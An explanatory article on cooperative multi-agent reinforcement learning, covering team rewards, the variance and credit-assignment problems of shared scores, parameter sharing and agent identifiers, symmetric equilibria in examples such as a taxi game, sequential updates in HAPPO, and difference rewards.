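# Parameter sharing and team rewards in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

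## Several agents trained on one team reward

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to increase a shared score, called the reward. An agent is any program that makes decisions, such as the controller of a warehouse robot, a traffic signal or a single unit in a video game. Language models now share rewards in this way too. *COSAC* (2026) studies pipelines of models and tool-using agents that act in a fixed order and share a single reward. Often one neural network controls every agent on the team.

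In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward for its action. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action based on what the agent has observed. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A value function gives the expected return from a situation if the agent keeps following its current policy. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return (Samvelyan, 2024, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*).

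Suppose two robots carry parcels from shelves to a loading dock, and each has a camera that covers the few metres around it. Their only reward is the number of parcels that reach the dock, whichever robot brought them. This is a team reward, meaning that every agent receives the same score for what the agents did together.

### The decentralized decision problem

The standard formal model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *A First Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by these parts:

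- a set of agents, and a set of states (where the robots and parcels really are);
- a set of actions for each agent; one action from every agent makes up a joint action;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and the joint action;
- a reward R(s, **a**) for taking joint action **a** in state s;
- a set of private observations for each agent, and their probabilities;
- a number of steps, or a discount factor.

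All the agents act simultaneously at each step. Each agent chooses its action using only its own past actions and observations, without access to the true state or the other agents' observations. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one policy per agent.

Private views make the problem very hard to solve exactly. If two robots each have five actions, two possible observations (path clear or path blocked) and four steps, each robot must choose an action for 15 possible observation histories. Each then has 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, deterministic policies, and the pair has about 9 × 10²⁰ joint policies. In the worst case, solving the problem exactly takes essentially doubly exponential time. Practical methods therefore improve one joint policy from sampled experience instead of searching all policies.

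The reward goes to the learning algorithm rather than to the robots. Amato points out that agents in these models do not base their actions on rewards and can operate where there are none. A trained robot in a real warehouse receives no reward and follows the policy learned from rewards during training.

### Policy gradients and baselines

One common way to improve a policy is to nudge its parameters in the direction that raises the expected return J. If τ stands for an episode, P(τ) for its probability under the current policy and G(τ) for its return, then

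$$\nabla J=\sum_\tau G(\tau)\,\nabla P(\tau)=\sum_\tau P(\tau)\,G(\tau)\,\nabla\log P(\tau)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,G\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\Big].$$

The second step uses the identity ∇P = P∇log P. The third holds because log P(τ) is a sum in which only the policy terms, log π(aₜ | hₜ), depend on the parameters. The algorithm plays an episode, then makes each action taken more probable, in proportion to the return.

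For a team, the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so agent *i*'s gradient contains only the terms for its own actions, multiplied by the team's return. As Amato recounts, Peshkin and colleagues showed in 2000 that if the agents each follow their own part of the gradient simultaneously, using the same data, they jointly improve the team's objective and reach a local optimum. The separate updates therefore agree on average, but each agent learns from individual samples, which can differ from that average.

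A baseline helps with that. It is a number b subtracted from the return before the update. It leaves the expected gradient alone as long as it does not depend on the agent's own action, because the probabilities of all actions add up to one and the gradient of a constant is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid h)\big]=b\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)=b\,\nabla 1=0.$$

Subtracting a baseline from the return can greatly reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. Suppose a robot picks a good route (return 101) or a poor one (return 99) with equal probability, and its single parameter is the log-odds of the good route. The gradient sample is 0.5 × 101 = 50.5 after the good route and −0.5 × 99 = −49.5 after the poor one. The mean is 0.5, which has the right sign, but each sample differs from it by 50. With a baseline of 100, both samples equal 0.5.

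### Why a shared score is hard to learn from

If a second robot joins and is still exploring, its random choices might make a difference of 10 parcels. Even with the baseline, the first robot's samples are then 5.5 or −4.5. Their mean is still 0.5, but their standard deviation is 5, so it takes about 100 episodes for the sampling error to shrink to the size of the mean. With ten such partners, it takes about 1,000 episodes.

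Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, gave this a general form. They compared the gradient estimate of an agent whose signal reflects everyone's actions with that of an agent whose signal averages the others' actions out. The extra variance is at most

$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B)^2}{1-\gamma^2},$$

where n is the number of agents, ε the most that any one agent's action can shift the expected return, and B a bound on the gradient of the log-policy. This is a ceiling, so it establishes that the noise *can* grow in step with the team, not that it always does. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, did find linear growth in a controlled congestion game. The practical cost is data: *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024)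 derives that a larger team must average more samples to keep the same ratio of signal to noise.

Even when its variance is low, a learning signal can be useless almost all the time. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) gives a toy problem with N agents and two actions each. As N grows, the chance that a sampled update points in the right direction falls exponentially, and the variance of the estimate falls too.

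Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent's action contributed to the team reward. One approach is to use difference rewards, which score each agent by how much its action changed the team reward.

Poor credit assignment also produces idle agents. A robot that parks in a corner receives the same reward as the partner that does the carrying, so a good episode makes parking more probable, along with every other action taken in it. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes how badly behaving agents receive positive rewards for the good behaviour of others. This part of the problem averages out with enough data, because the expected gradient distinguishes parking from useful work.

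*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes the "lazy agent" problem using a two-player soccer team whose reward is goals scored. Once one player shoots better than the other, the team scores less on average when the weaker player shoots, so the weaker player learns not to. More data does not fix this, because not shooting is the correct choice given the partner's present skill. But the weaker player then never gets the practice that would have made both players good scorers.

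*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in language models. In its system, one agent plans and another carries out the reasoning. Both use the same weights and are rewarded only for the final outcome. The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to that agent's contribution and recording how far the next output shifted. Both agents had influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent had much less and often just summarized or copied the planner. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%, a difference of only three problems, so the influence measurements are the stronger evidence. The training formula contributed to the problem along with the shared reward, because it divided by the number of turns and so favoured short exchanges.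 Removing that term reduced the reasoning agent's idleness but did not end it.

The last difficulty is that partners change as they learn. Each robot is part of the other's environment, so if the second robot's policy were fixed, the first would face an ordinary single-agent problem. But the second is learning too, and a route that was clear last week may now be the one it usually takes. An agent also has trouble telling a teammate's exploration from chance, a point that *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) traces to work by Claus and Boutilier in 1998. Methods that learn values separately for each agent may never converge under these conditions.

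### What agents may know in training and in use

Training arrangements differ in who may see what, and when. Amato sorts them into three.

In centralized training and execution, one controller reads every camera and issues every command, which turns the team into a single agent. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and ten have almost 10 million. The controller also needs fast and reliable communication with the robots for as long as they work.

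In decentralized training and execution, each robot learns separately from its own actions, its own observations and the team reward. Any single-agent method can be used, and this approach is the only option when the robots must learn during deployment without first training in a simulator.

Centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE) falls between these and is the most common. During training, the algorithm can use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' observations and network weights. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. Many CTDE methods use a centralized critic, a network that estimates the team's future reward from everyone's information and is discarded after training. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, traces the idea to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s and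 notes that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined CTDE. He uses the term broadly, for any learning that relies on information or coordination that is absent during execution. In that sense, training several agents with the same network is itself a form of CTDE.

The extra information often does not help. Amato reports that, for methods that pair a policy with a critic, the centralized and decentralized versions are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions and often similar in practice.

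### Self-play is not parameter sharing

Parameter sharing means using one set of network weights as the policy of several agents. In the cooperative case, self-play means training an agent with partners that the same learner controls. The term also refers to the score these partners reach together, whereas cross-play refers to the score that agents from separate training runs reach when paired.

Papers use the term "self-play" inconsistently. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as deploying an algorithm against copies of itself, without specifying whether the copies have the same weights. In *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (2023), one agent learns while its partners are frozen recent copies of it. In *Competitive Policy Optimization* (2020), self-play means that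 one model picks both players' moves, which makes it the same as parameter sharing. That paper uses a different name for training a separate model for each player.

Self-play and weight sharing can each occur without the other. *When Will You Hand It Over?* (2026) trains a robot to receive a parcel by cooperative self-play with a simulated giver. The two share no weights. They have different networks, one with a recurrent memory and one without, and training updates them in turn, ten iterations at a time. Conversely, two robots could run on one network but work in separate halls, each beside a forklift with a fixed program, so that neither ever trains with a partner that is also learning.

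### Common-payoff games and Nash equilibrium

Strip the warehouse down to a single moment. The robots meet head-on in an aisle and each must keep to its own left or its own right. If they choose alike they pass; otherwise they block each other. Each cell holds one number, which both robots receive:

| | Robot B keeps left | Robot B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A keeps left** | 10 | 0 |
| **Robot A keeps right** | 0 | 10 |

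In each cell of a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Both cells with a 10 are Nash equilibria, because a robot that switches sides alone reduces the payoff from 10 to 0. The robots are also in equilibrium if each picks its side by a separate fair coin toss, because left and right then both earn 5 on average.

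The best cell of a common-payoff game is always an equilibrium, but worse cells can be equilibria too. A shared reward therefore does not guarantee the best result, even though it removes every conflict of interest. Suppose the right-hand side of the aisle is slower, so "both right" gives a reward of only 6. That cell is still an equilibrium, and two robots that have settled there will stay, because they would both have to switch sides at once to do better.

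In the original table, neither side is better, so each robot can know that either may earn 10 and still not know which to choose. Two robots that train together will usually settle on one side, but another pair, trained separately from the first, may settle on the other.

An agent trained on a team reward may aim at the outcome that is good for the team and still fail to coordinate with its partner. A left-keeping robot from one building and a right-keeping robot from the other score 0 when paired, though both learned only from the team reward. Two robots with per-agent rewards, each based only on the parcels that robot carries, may pass each other without trouble, because a blocked aisle lowers both their rewards.

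## Training one policy to control every agent

With parameter sharing, both warehouse robots run copies of the same network with identical weights. Each robot feeds its own camera image and history into its copy and samples an action from the output probabilities. Because their inputs usually differ, one robot can wait at a shelf while the other drives to the dock.

### The pooled update

Training repeats a short cycle:

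1. All n agents play an episode with the current weights θ, each acting on its own history.
2. The algorithm puts every agent's observations and actions into one batch, together with the team reward.
3. For each action in the batch, it computes the change in θ that would make the action more probable, and multiplies this change by the return minus a baseline.
4. It adds up the results and updates θ once. Every agent plays the next episode with the new weights.

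In symbols, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[(G-b)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^i_t\mid h^i_t)\Big].$$

When each agent has its own network, the sum over agents is the same, but each term changes only one agent's weights. *CocoRNA* (Hu, Luo and Li, 2026) trains a team this way to design RNA molecules, with each agent filling in one segment of the sequence or one type of structure.

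When the agents share a team reward, summing their gradients gives the exact gradient of the team's expected return. This is generally not true when each agent has its own reward, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

A common version of the pooled update is MAPPO, short for multi-agent proximal policy optimization. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write its objective as

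$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\big(\rho_i A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(a^i\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^i\mid s)}.$$

Here A is the advantage, which measures how much better the joint action is than the team's average from that state. The ratio ρᵢ is the new probability of agent *i*'s action divided by its probability when the agent took it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1 in a single update. Because A is the same for all n agents, pooling does not solve credit assignment.

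### What pooling saves

The shared network learns from every agent's experience. If each of 17 agents contributes 4,000 samples, a shared policy trains on 68,000 samples, while a separate policy for each agent trains on only 4,000. The gain is less than 17-fold, however, because all the samples from one step have the same team reward.

Suppose n robots each pick a good or a poor route with equal probability. The team delivers 100 parcels, plus one for each good route and minus one for each poor route. As before, the parameter is the log-odds of the good route and the baseline is 100. With separate parameters, each robot's gradient samples have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of (n − 1)/4. With one shared parameter, the pooled sample has a mean of n/2 and a variance of n(n − 1)/2. For ten robots, averaging over episodes reduces the sampling error to the size of the mean after nine episodes with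 separate parameters and after 1.8 with a shared one. Sharing gives the parameter ten times as many samples per episode but cuts the number of episodes needed only fivefold. With two robots, it doesn't cut the number at all, because their two samples are always equal in this example.

Sharing one policy also saves memory, since one network replaces n. It reduces computing time less. Zhong and colleagues timed a million steps on a simulated walking robot with six agents. Updates took 12.2 seconds with shared parameters and 25.4 seconds with separate ones, but the complete runs took 383 and 409 seconds. On a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, updates took 71.3 seconds with shared parameters and 76.7 seconds with separate ones.

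Whether sharing improves the final result depends on the task. *Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) compared one fully shared network with separate networks on three benchmarks. The shared network did better in Level-Based Foraging, where agents gather food together, and in SMACv2, a set of battles from the video game StarCraft II. In both, agents that work well together act fairly alike, heading for the same food or firing at the nearest enemy. Separate networks did better in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which divides the joints of one simulated robot among several agents. A front leg and a hind leg need different movements even though the agents controlling them observe the same global state.

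Sharing parameters can also make training either more or less stable. Le and Ta (2026) note in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* that pooling all agents' samples into one large batch reduces the variance of the update, but that a bad update from one agent's data can change every agent's policy. With separate networks, it would change only that agent's policy.

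### Agent identifiers

An agent identifier is an extra input to the shared network that indicates which agent it is acting for. It is usually a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per agent that has a 1 in the agent's position and 0 elsewhere. With two robots, one gets (1, 0) and the other gets (0, 1).

If o is the agent's observation, the first layer of the network computes

$$W o + w_i + b,$$

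where wᵢ is the column of weights that belongs to agent *i*'s position. The identifier therefore gives each agent its own offset in the first layer, while all other weights remain common. Later layers can turn this offset into different behaviour, and a large enough network can in principle represent a completely different policy for every agent.

Learning such policies is harder than representing them. If two agents need different actions for similar observations, their gradients push the shared weights in conflicting directions. Zhong and colleagues call this interference and report that shared networks with agent identifiers perform poorly when agents have different abilities and goals.

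Identifiers can still change training considerably. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained agents with a shared network to reach a single goal on grids of different sizes, with up to half the cells occupied. An episode counted as a success if every agent arrived. With identifiers, the agents coordinated on small, sparsely filled grids and failed on large or crowded ones. Without them, the errors in the network's value estimates varied little, but success no longer depended on crowding, and there was no range of conditions in which the agents coordinated. Steady learning therefore did not indicate good coordination. Each agent earned its own reward for arriving, so the experiment is evidence about identifiers more than about team rewards.

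### When copies must act differently

Without an identifier, agents with the same input must use the same action probabilities. They can still act differently by chance, but this becomes a worse way to divide the work as the team grows.

Zhong and colleagues give an extreme case. An even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1 once, without observing anything. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose one number and the second half all choose the other, and 0 otherwise. Separate policies can earn 1 every time because each agent can learn its own fixed action.

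Now let all the agents choose 0 with the same probability p. Each of the two winning combinations requires n/2 zeros and n/2 ones from particular agents, so the expected reward is

$$J(p)=2\,p^{n/2}(1-p)^{n/2}=2\,[\,p(1-p)\,]^{n/2}.$$

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, which gives

$$J\big(\tfrac12\big)=2\cdot\Big(\tfrac14\Big)^{n/2}=\frac{2}{2^n}.$$

The best shared policy earns 0.5 with two agents, 0.125 with four and about 0.002 with ten. It is "exponentially suboptimal" in the sense that adding two agents divides its reward by four.

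Much of this loss arises because the reward requires specific agents in each half. If any even split earned the reward, ten agents tossing fair coins would succeed in 252 of 1,024 cases, or about 25%. Adding an agent identifier to the input removes the loss entirely, since the network can learn to output 0 for agents 1 to 5 and 1 for the rest. Any other input that reliably separates the two halves would also work, such as whether an agent starts at one end of the warehouse or the other.

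Differences in equipment do not always help. *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses one network for several types of StarCraft unit. The network scores every action any type can perform, and a mask then removes the actions a given unit lacks. For example, a Marine can move and attack, while a Medivac can move and heal.

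To motivate the design, Yu and colleagues describe a game with two groups of N agents. The team earns 1 only if each agent picks the action that bears its own number within its group. A fully shared policy earns at most (1/N)²ᴺ on average, which for N = 5 is about one in ten million. Masks alone do not restore the full reward of 1, although Yu and colleagues conclude that they do. The masks differ only between groups, but the N members of each group must choose N different actions. Unless their inputs differ, those members all draw from the same probabilities, so the agents also need identifiers.

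### Games in which sharing loses nothing

A contrary result comes from Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*. They define a class of games in which the best shared policy earns as much as the best collection of separate ones. A Markov game is a multi-agent decision problem with a state that changes in response to the joint action. It is homogeneous if it meets these conditions:

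- All agents have the same possible actions, and the state consists of one local state per agent, such as its position and speed, from a common set of possibilities.
- Swapping agents, along with their local states and actions, leaves the probabilities of what happens next unchanged and swaps their rewards accordingly.
- Each agent observes the full state from its own point of view, and agents that swap places also swap observations.

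The proof works by swapping two agents. Suppose robot A is at the shelf, robot B is at the dock, and each follows an optimal policy. If they trade places, the problem is the same except that the names are exchanged. The action that was optimal for A at the shelf is now optimal for B, which has the observation that A had. One function from observations to actions can therefore control both robots.

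This argument also requires the agents to be in different local states, a condition the definition omits. If two robots are in the same state, swapping them changes nothing, and a shared policy must give them the same action probabilities even when the best plan sends one left and the other right. A shared policy can therefore do worse than separate policies in a one-step game between identical players, even if the game meets all three conditions.

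The omission matters little in Chen and colleagues' examples. In Cooperative Navigation, N agents spread out over a plane to cover N landmarks, and their random positions almost never coincide. Other examples are drones that survey an area together and StarCraft teams of a single unit type. A team of small, fast agents and big, slow ones does not qualify, because swapping a fast agent with a slow one changes how they move. The requirement of full observation also excludes the warehouse, because each camera covers only a few metres.

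The theorem guarantees that a good shared policy exists, but not that sharing is the best way to find it. In the same paper's experiments, agents kept their own networks but averaged weights with one another during training. Averaging helped when agents exchanged information sparingly, but it worsened results in a predator-prey task when every agent communicated with every other. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents with similar weights explore less and so settle on worse policies.

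### The taxi game and Nash equilibrium

Two self-driving taxis show what happens when copies in the same situation should do different things. The example is from Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*. One group of passengers wants to go home and another wants to go to work. Each taxi picks a group, and both taxis receive the number in the cell:

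| | Taxi B drives home | Taxi B drives to work |
|---|---|---|
| **Taxi A drives home** | 1 | 2 |
| **Taxi A drives to work** | 2 | 1 |

If both taxis drive to work with probability p, they make different choices with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected reward is 1 + 2p(1 − p). The best symmetric policy is a fair coin toss, which earns 1.5, while two separate policies can earn 2.

By contrast, the robots in the aisle earn 10 when they choose alike, so a single shared rule such as "keep left" gets the full reward. Tossing a coin is also an equilibrium for them, but shared training easily moves away from it because any small shift in the shared policy toward one side raises the average reward above 5.

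In the taxi game, retraining one taxi alone cannot improve on 1.5, because as long as taxi B tosses a fair coin, both of taxi A's choices earn 1.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that in a common-payoff game, any policy that is locally optimal among symmetric policies is a Nash equilibrium. "Locally optimal" means that no small symmetric change raises the reward. The theorem shows that no change by a single agent, however large, raises it either. The theorem concerns symmetries between agents, not between the labels of actions.

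The proof works by contradiction. Suppose one agent could gain an amount g by switching to some action. Instead of letting it switch, have all n interchangeable agents move a tiny probability δ to that action. The expected reward then changes by

$$n\,\delta\,g+O(\delta^2).$$

The first term covers cases where exactly one agent's action changes, and each of these gains g on average. The second covers cases where two or more change at once, which might do harm but are far rarer. With ten agents and δ = 0.001, exactly one action changes about 1% of the time, and two or more change about 0.0045% of the time. For small enough δ, the gain outweighs any harm. A small symmetric change would then have raised the reward, so the policy was not a local optimum.

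Once a shared policy has reached such an optimum, updating a single agent's weights cannot help, and any further improvement requires at least two agents to change. This guarantee assumes that training reaches a local optimum in the space of action probabilities, which may be impossible to check for a neural network. The proof also requires that a policy can shift a little probability onto any single action, which a policy that draws a steering angle from a bell curve cannot do.

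Joint changes that treat the agents differently are another matter. If taxi A drives to work with probability 0.5 + x and taxi B with probability 0.5 − x, the expected reward is

$$1.5+2x^2.$$

With x = 0.1 it is 1.52, and with x = 0.5 it is 2. So the coin toss is the best symmetric policy and an equilibrium, but even a slight coordinated difference between the taxis improves on it. Emmons and colleagues show more generally that, in a non-degenerate game, a symmetric local optimum withstands small joint changes if and only if it is deterministic. For a randomizing policy, "non-degenerate" means roughly that the reward depends on which actions the agents draw.

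A deterministic policy can withstand these changes even when it is not the best one overall. In another example from the same paper, ten robots earn 1 if all of them play *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one plays *b* and the other nine play *c*. A shared policy reaches the second outcome most often by playing *b* with probability 0.1 and *c* otherwise, but this succeeds only about 39% of the time. Playing *a* is therefore the best symmetric policy, and no small change improves it.

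Emmons and colleagues tested how often the best symmetric policy randomizes. They generated 100 symmetric common-payoff games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions, and searched each game 20 times for the best symmetric policy. When the payoffs were random, this policy randomized in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on the size of the game, so small asymmetric changes could improve it. In games built to reward matching actions, it never randomized. The taxi game is therefore not a rare exception, though real tasks may have more structure than games with random payoffs.

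Two simple methods solve the taxi problem while keeping all the weights shared. If the taxis play repeatedly and can see each other's choices, both can follow a policy of choosing routes by coin toss until their choices differ, then keeping those routes. On average, one round fails before they differ. Randomly assigning each taxi a number avoids failed rounds altogether. The taxis are interchangeable before the assignment, but afterwards each can follow the instruction for its own number. Emmons and colleagues describe the general case as a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls. If any agent may end up in any role, choosing one plan for all roles is a symmetric problem even when the roles are very different.

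### Sharing part of the network

Identifiers leave nearly everything in common, and fully separate networks give up the pooled data. Several methods fall between them:

| Method | What the agents share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | all weights but one column per agent | an offset in the first layer |
| Selective sharing | a whole network within each group | one network per group |
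| Pruning | one dense network | which units each agent uses |
| Weight masks | one set of weights | a learned mask over individual weights |
| Spectral sharing | the directions in each weight matrix | the strength of some directions |
| Hypernetwork | a network that generates weights | the generated weights |

Selective sharing, which Christianos and colleagues introduced in 2021, sorts agents into groups early in training and gives each group its own network. It suits teams with a few clear types of agent, but its performance depends heavily on how the agents are sorted. Kim and colleagues found that it did poorly in Level-Based Foraging and SMACv2, which they attribute to its reliance on early data. Agents within a group also need the same kinds of observations and actions.

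Pruning and masks let agents share a network without being put into fixed groups. Pruning switches off different units for different agents, so each agent uses its own part of the network. Kaleidoscope, published in 2024, learns a separate mask over the individual weights for each agent. The agents can then have quite different policies while still learning from each other's data, but the masks take up a lot of memory. For A agents sharing a layer with d inputs and d outputs, the weights and masks take (A + 1)d² numbers. With d = 64 and ten agents, that is 45,056, more than the 40,960 in ten separate layers.

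Spectral sharing, the method in Kim and colleagues' paper, needs far fewer. It writes each weight matrix as

$$W_i=U\,\mathrm{diag}(s_i)\,V^{\top}.$$

The columns of V are directions in the layer's input, the columns of U are the matching directions in its output, and the entries of sᵢ set how strongly each input direction affects the output. All agents use the same U and V. They also share part of sᵢ, about half in most of the experiments, and a learned mask for each agent weakens or switches off the rest. An extra training term encourages the agents' masks to differ. The same layer now takes at most 2d² + d + Ad numbers, or 8,896 for ten agents.

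With 1,024 agents, agent-specific parts made up 99.9% of everything stored under Kaleidoscope, 32% under pruning and 15% under spectral sharing. Spectral sharing still matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks, both where uniform behaviour worked and where agents needed different roles.

Removing the training term that keeps the masks different substantially lowered the simulated robots' scores. So a shared network that can represent different roles may not develop them without an added training term. Kim and colleagues tested the method only with algorithms that reuse old experience, not with MAPPO, which learns from fresh episodes.

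A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. In HyperMARL, which Tessera and colleagues presented in 2025, the agents share a hypernetwork that generates the policy weights for each agent. Experience from the whole team trains the hypernetwork, but the agents' policies need not have any weights in common.

### Separate policies updated in turn

The remaining option is to share no policy weights. This removes the taxi problem, since each agent can learn its own action, but it must again learn while its partners are changing.

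Zhong and colleagues illustrate it with a game for two agents. If both play 0, they earn 0; if they play different actions, they earn 2; and if both play 1, they earn −1. Suppose each currently plays 0 with probability 0.7, so they earn 0.75 on average. If one agent keeps this policy, the other earns 1.1 on average by always playing 1 and 0.6 by always playing 0, so each agent does best to switch to 1. If both switch at once, they earn −1, the worst possible result. If one switches first and the other then responds to the new policy, the second does best to always play 0, and they earn 2.

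Their algorithm HAPPO, short for heterogeneous-agent proximal policy optimization, therefore updates the agents one after another, in a new random order each time. It relies on an identity that splits the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent:

$$A(s,\mathbf a)=\sum_{m=1}^{n}A^{m}\big(s,\,a^{1:m-1},\,a^{m}\big).$$

Each term is the gain from agent *m*'s action, given the actions of the agents before it in the order. If every agent in turn picks an action with a positive term, the joint action is better than average. In an idealized version with exact advantages, the team's expected return never falls from one round to the next, and the policies approach a Nash equilibrium. As with shared policies, this equilibrium may be worse than the best joint policy.

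MAPPO normally shares weights between agents and updates them all at once, while HAPPO does neither, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. In a hard counterattack task from a football simulator, HAPPO scored in 88% of episodes and MAPPO in 77%. To test sharing alone, Zhong and colleagues made HAPPO's agents share weights on a simulated walking robot. The final policies performed worse, and the drop was larger with six agents than with two. In StarCraft battles between mostly similar units, HAPPO with separate weights won about as often as MAPPO or more often, so sharing wasn't necessary for good final results there.

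Updating in turn has a cost that grows with the team. The episodes come from the old policies, so when agent *m*'s turn arrives, the algorithm must reweight them to reflect what the earlier agents have changed. The weight is a product of probability ratios,

$$\prod_{k=1}^{m-1}\frac{\pi^k_{\text{new}}(a^k\mid s)}{\pi^k_{\text{old}}(a^k\mid s)}.$$

If 16 earlier agents have each made an action 1.5 times as probable, the 17th agent's sample is weighted about 657 times as heavily. Le and Ta prove that the variance of the advantage estimate can grow exponentially with the number of agents. On a humanoid with 17 agents, they measured variances above one million, compared with 1 for the first agent in the order.

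The proposed remedy is to cap the product at 1. This biases the estimate slightly, but its variance no longer grows with team size, and the policies still converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In the experiments, the variance stayed around 1. When every algorithm used separate weights for each agent, the capped version of HAPPO did best overall on nine simulated-robot tasks. MAPPO was slightly ahead in a StarCraft battle with 27 identical units but did worse in one with mixed units.

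Le and Ta also ran these algorithms with shared weights on three StarCraft battles. The original HAPPO had the most erratic results of the four methods they compared, and in one battle some runs never converged. Training with the cap was stable in all three battles.

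## Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

Sharing weights, splitting them or updating agents in turn all leave the reward unchanged. Another approach is to change what each agent is rewarded for. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) asked what private reward to give each of many learning agents so that their separate learning raises the score of the whole system. They were considering systems too large for a central controller, such as data networks and constellations of satellites.

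### Factored and learnable rewards

Let z stand for the joint action and G(z) for the team reward. Wolpert and Tumer set two requirements for a private reward:

- It is *factored* if, with the other agents' actions held fixed, an agent can raise it only by raising the team reward.
- It is *learnable* to the extent that it depends on the agent's own action and not on the others'. The measure is a ratio: how much the private reward changes on average when the agent's own action varies, divided by how much it changes when the others' actions vary.

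The team reward is factored by definition, but it is hard to learn from in a large team. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* compares it to stock options, which tie an employee's pay to the company's success. In a large company, employees can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

A reward that depends only on the agent's own action is perfectly learnable but usually not factored. Suppose two agents each pick a positive or negative number, and the team earns the product. Agent 1 should pick a higher number if agent 2's is positive and a lower number if it is negative, so no reward based on agent 1's number alone can be right in both cases.

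The difference reward is a compromise. It subtracts what the team would have earned if agent *i* had taken some fixed default action cᵢ while the others acted as they did:

$$D_i(z)=G(z)-G(z_{-i},c_i).$$

Here z₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. If agent *i* switches from action a to action a′ and nobody else changes, then

$$D_i(a')-D_i(a)=\big[G(a')-G(c_i)\big]-\big[G(a)-G(c_i)\big]=G(a')-G(a).$$

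The subtracted term does not depend on agent *i*'s action, so when only that action changes, the agent's reward changes by exactly as much as the team's. This makes the reward factored. Wolpert and Tumer named this reward the "wonderful life utility", after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him.

The subtraction also removes noise. In the earlier warehouse example, a partner's random choices hid the effect of a robot's own route. If the two robots' effects add up, the partner's effect is the same in both terms of Dᵢ and cancels. Once a baseline has removed any constant, every sample moves the robot's policy in the right direction.

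Difference rewards have the same Nash equilibria as the team reward, because an agent that changes its policy alone gains or loses the same amount under either. So the robots in the aisle can still get stuck on the slower side.

### Three agents and three sites

Suppose sites A, B and C are worth 10, 6 and 4, and the team earns the value of every site that at least one agent covers. Agents 1 and 2 are at A and agent 3 is at B, so G = 16. Suppose also that the default is for an agent to be absent. Without agent 1, the team still earns 16, so D₁ = 0, and D₂ = 0 for the same reason. Without agent 3, the team earns 10, so D₃ = 6.

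With agents 2 and 3 where they are, agent 1 has these options:

| Agent 1 goes to | Team reward | Difference reward | Aristocrat utility | Equal share of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0 | −1.33 | 5 |
| B | 16 | 0 | −1.33 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 4 | +2.67 | 4 |

Moving to C raises both the team reward and agent 1's difference reward by 4. If the agents at a site split its value equally, agent 1 would stay at A, because its share there is 5 and it would get only 4 at C. Equal shares are therefore not factored.

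The "aristocrat utility" replaces the fixed default with an average over the agent's own possible actions:

$$A_i(z)=G(z)-\sum_a p_i(a)\,G(z_{-i},a).$$

With equal weights, the average for agent 1 is (16 + 16 + 20)/3 = 17.33. Subtracting it gives a reward of −1.33 at A and +2.67 at C. The gap is again 4, but the sign now shows whether an action was better or worse than the agent's average choice. Tumer and Wolpert report in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that this reward is the most learnable of all difference rewards under certain approximations.

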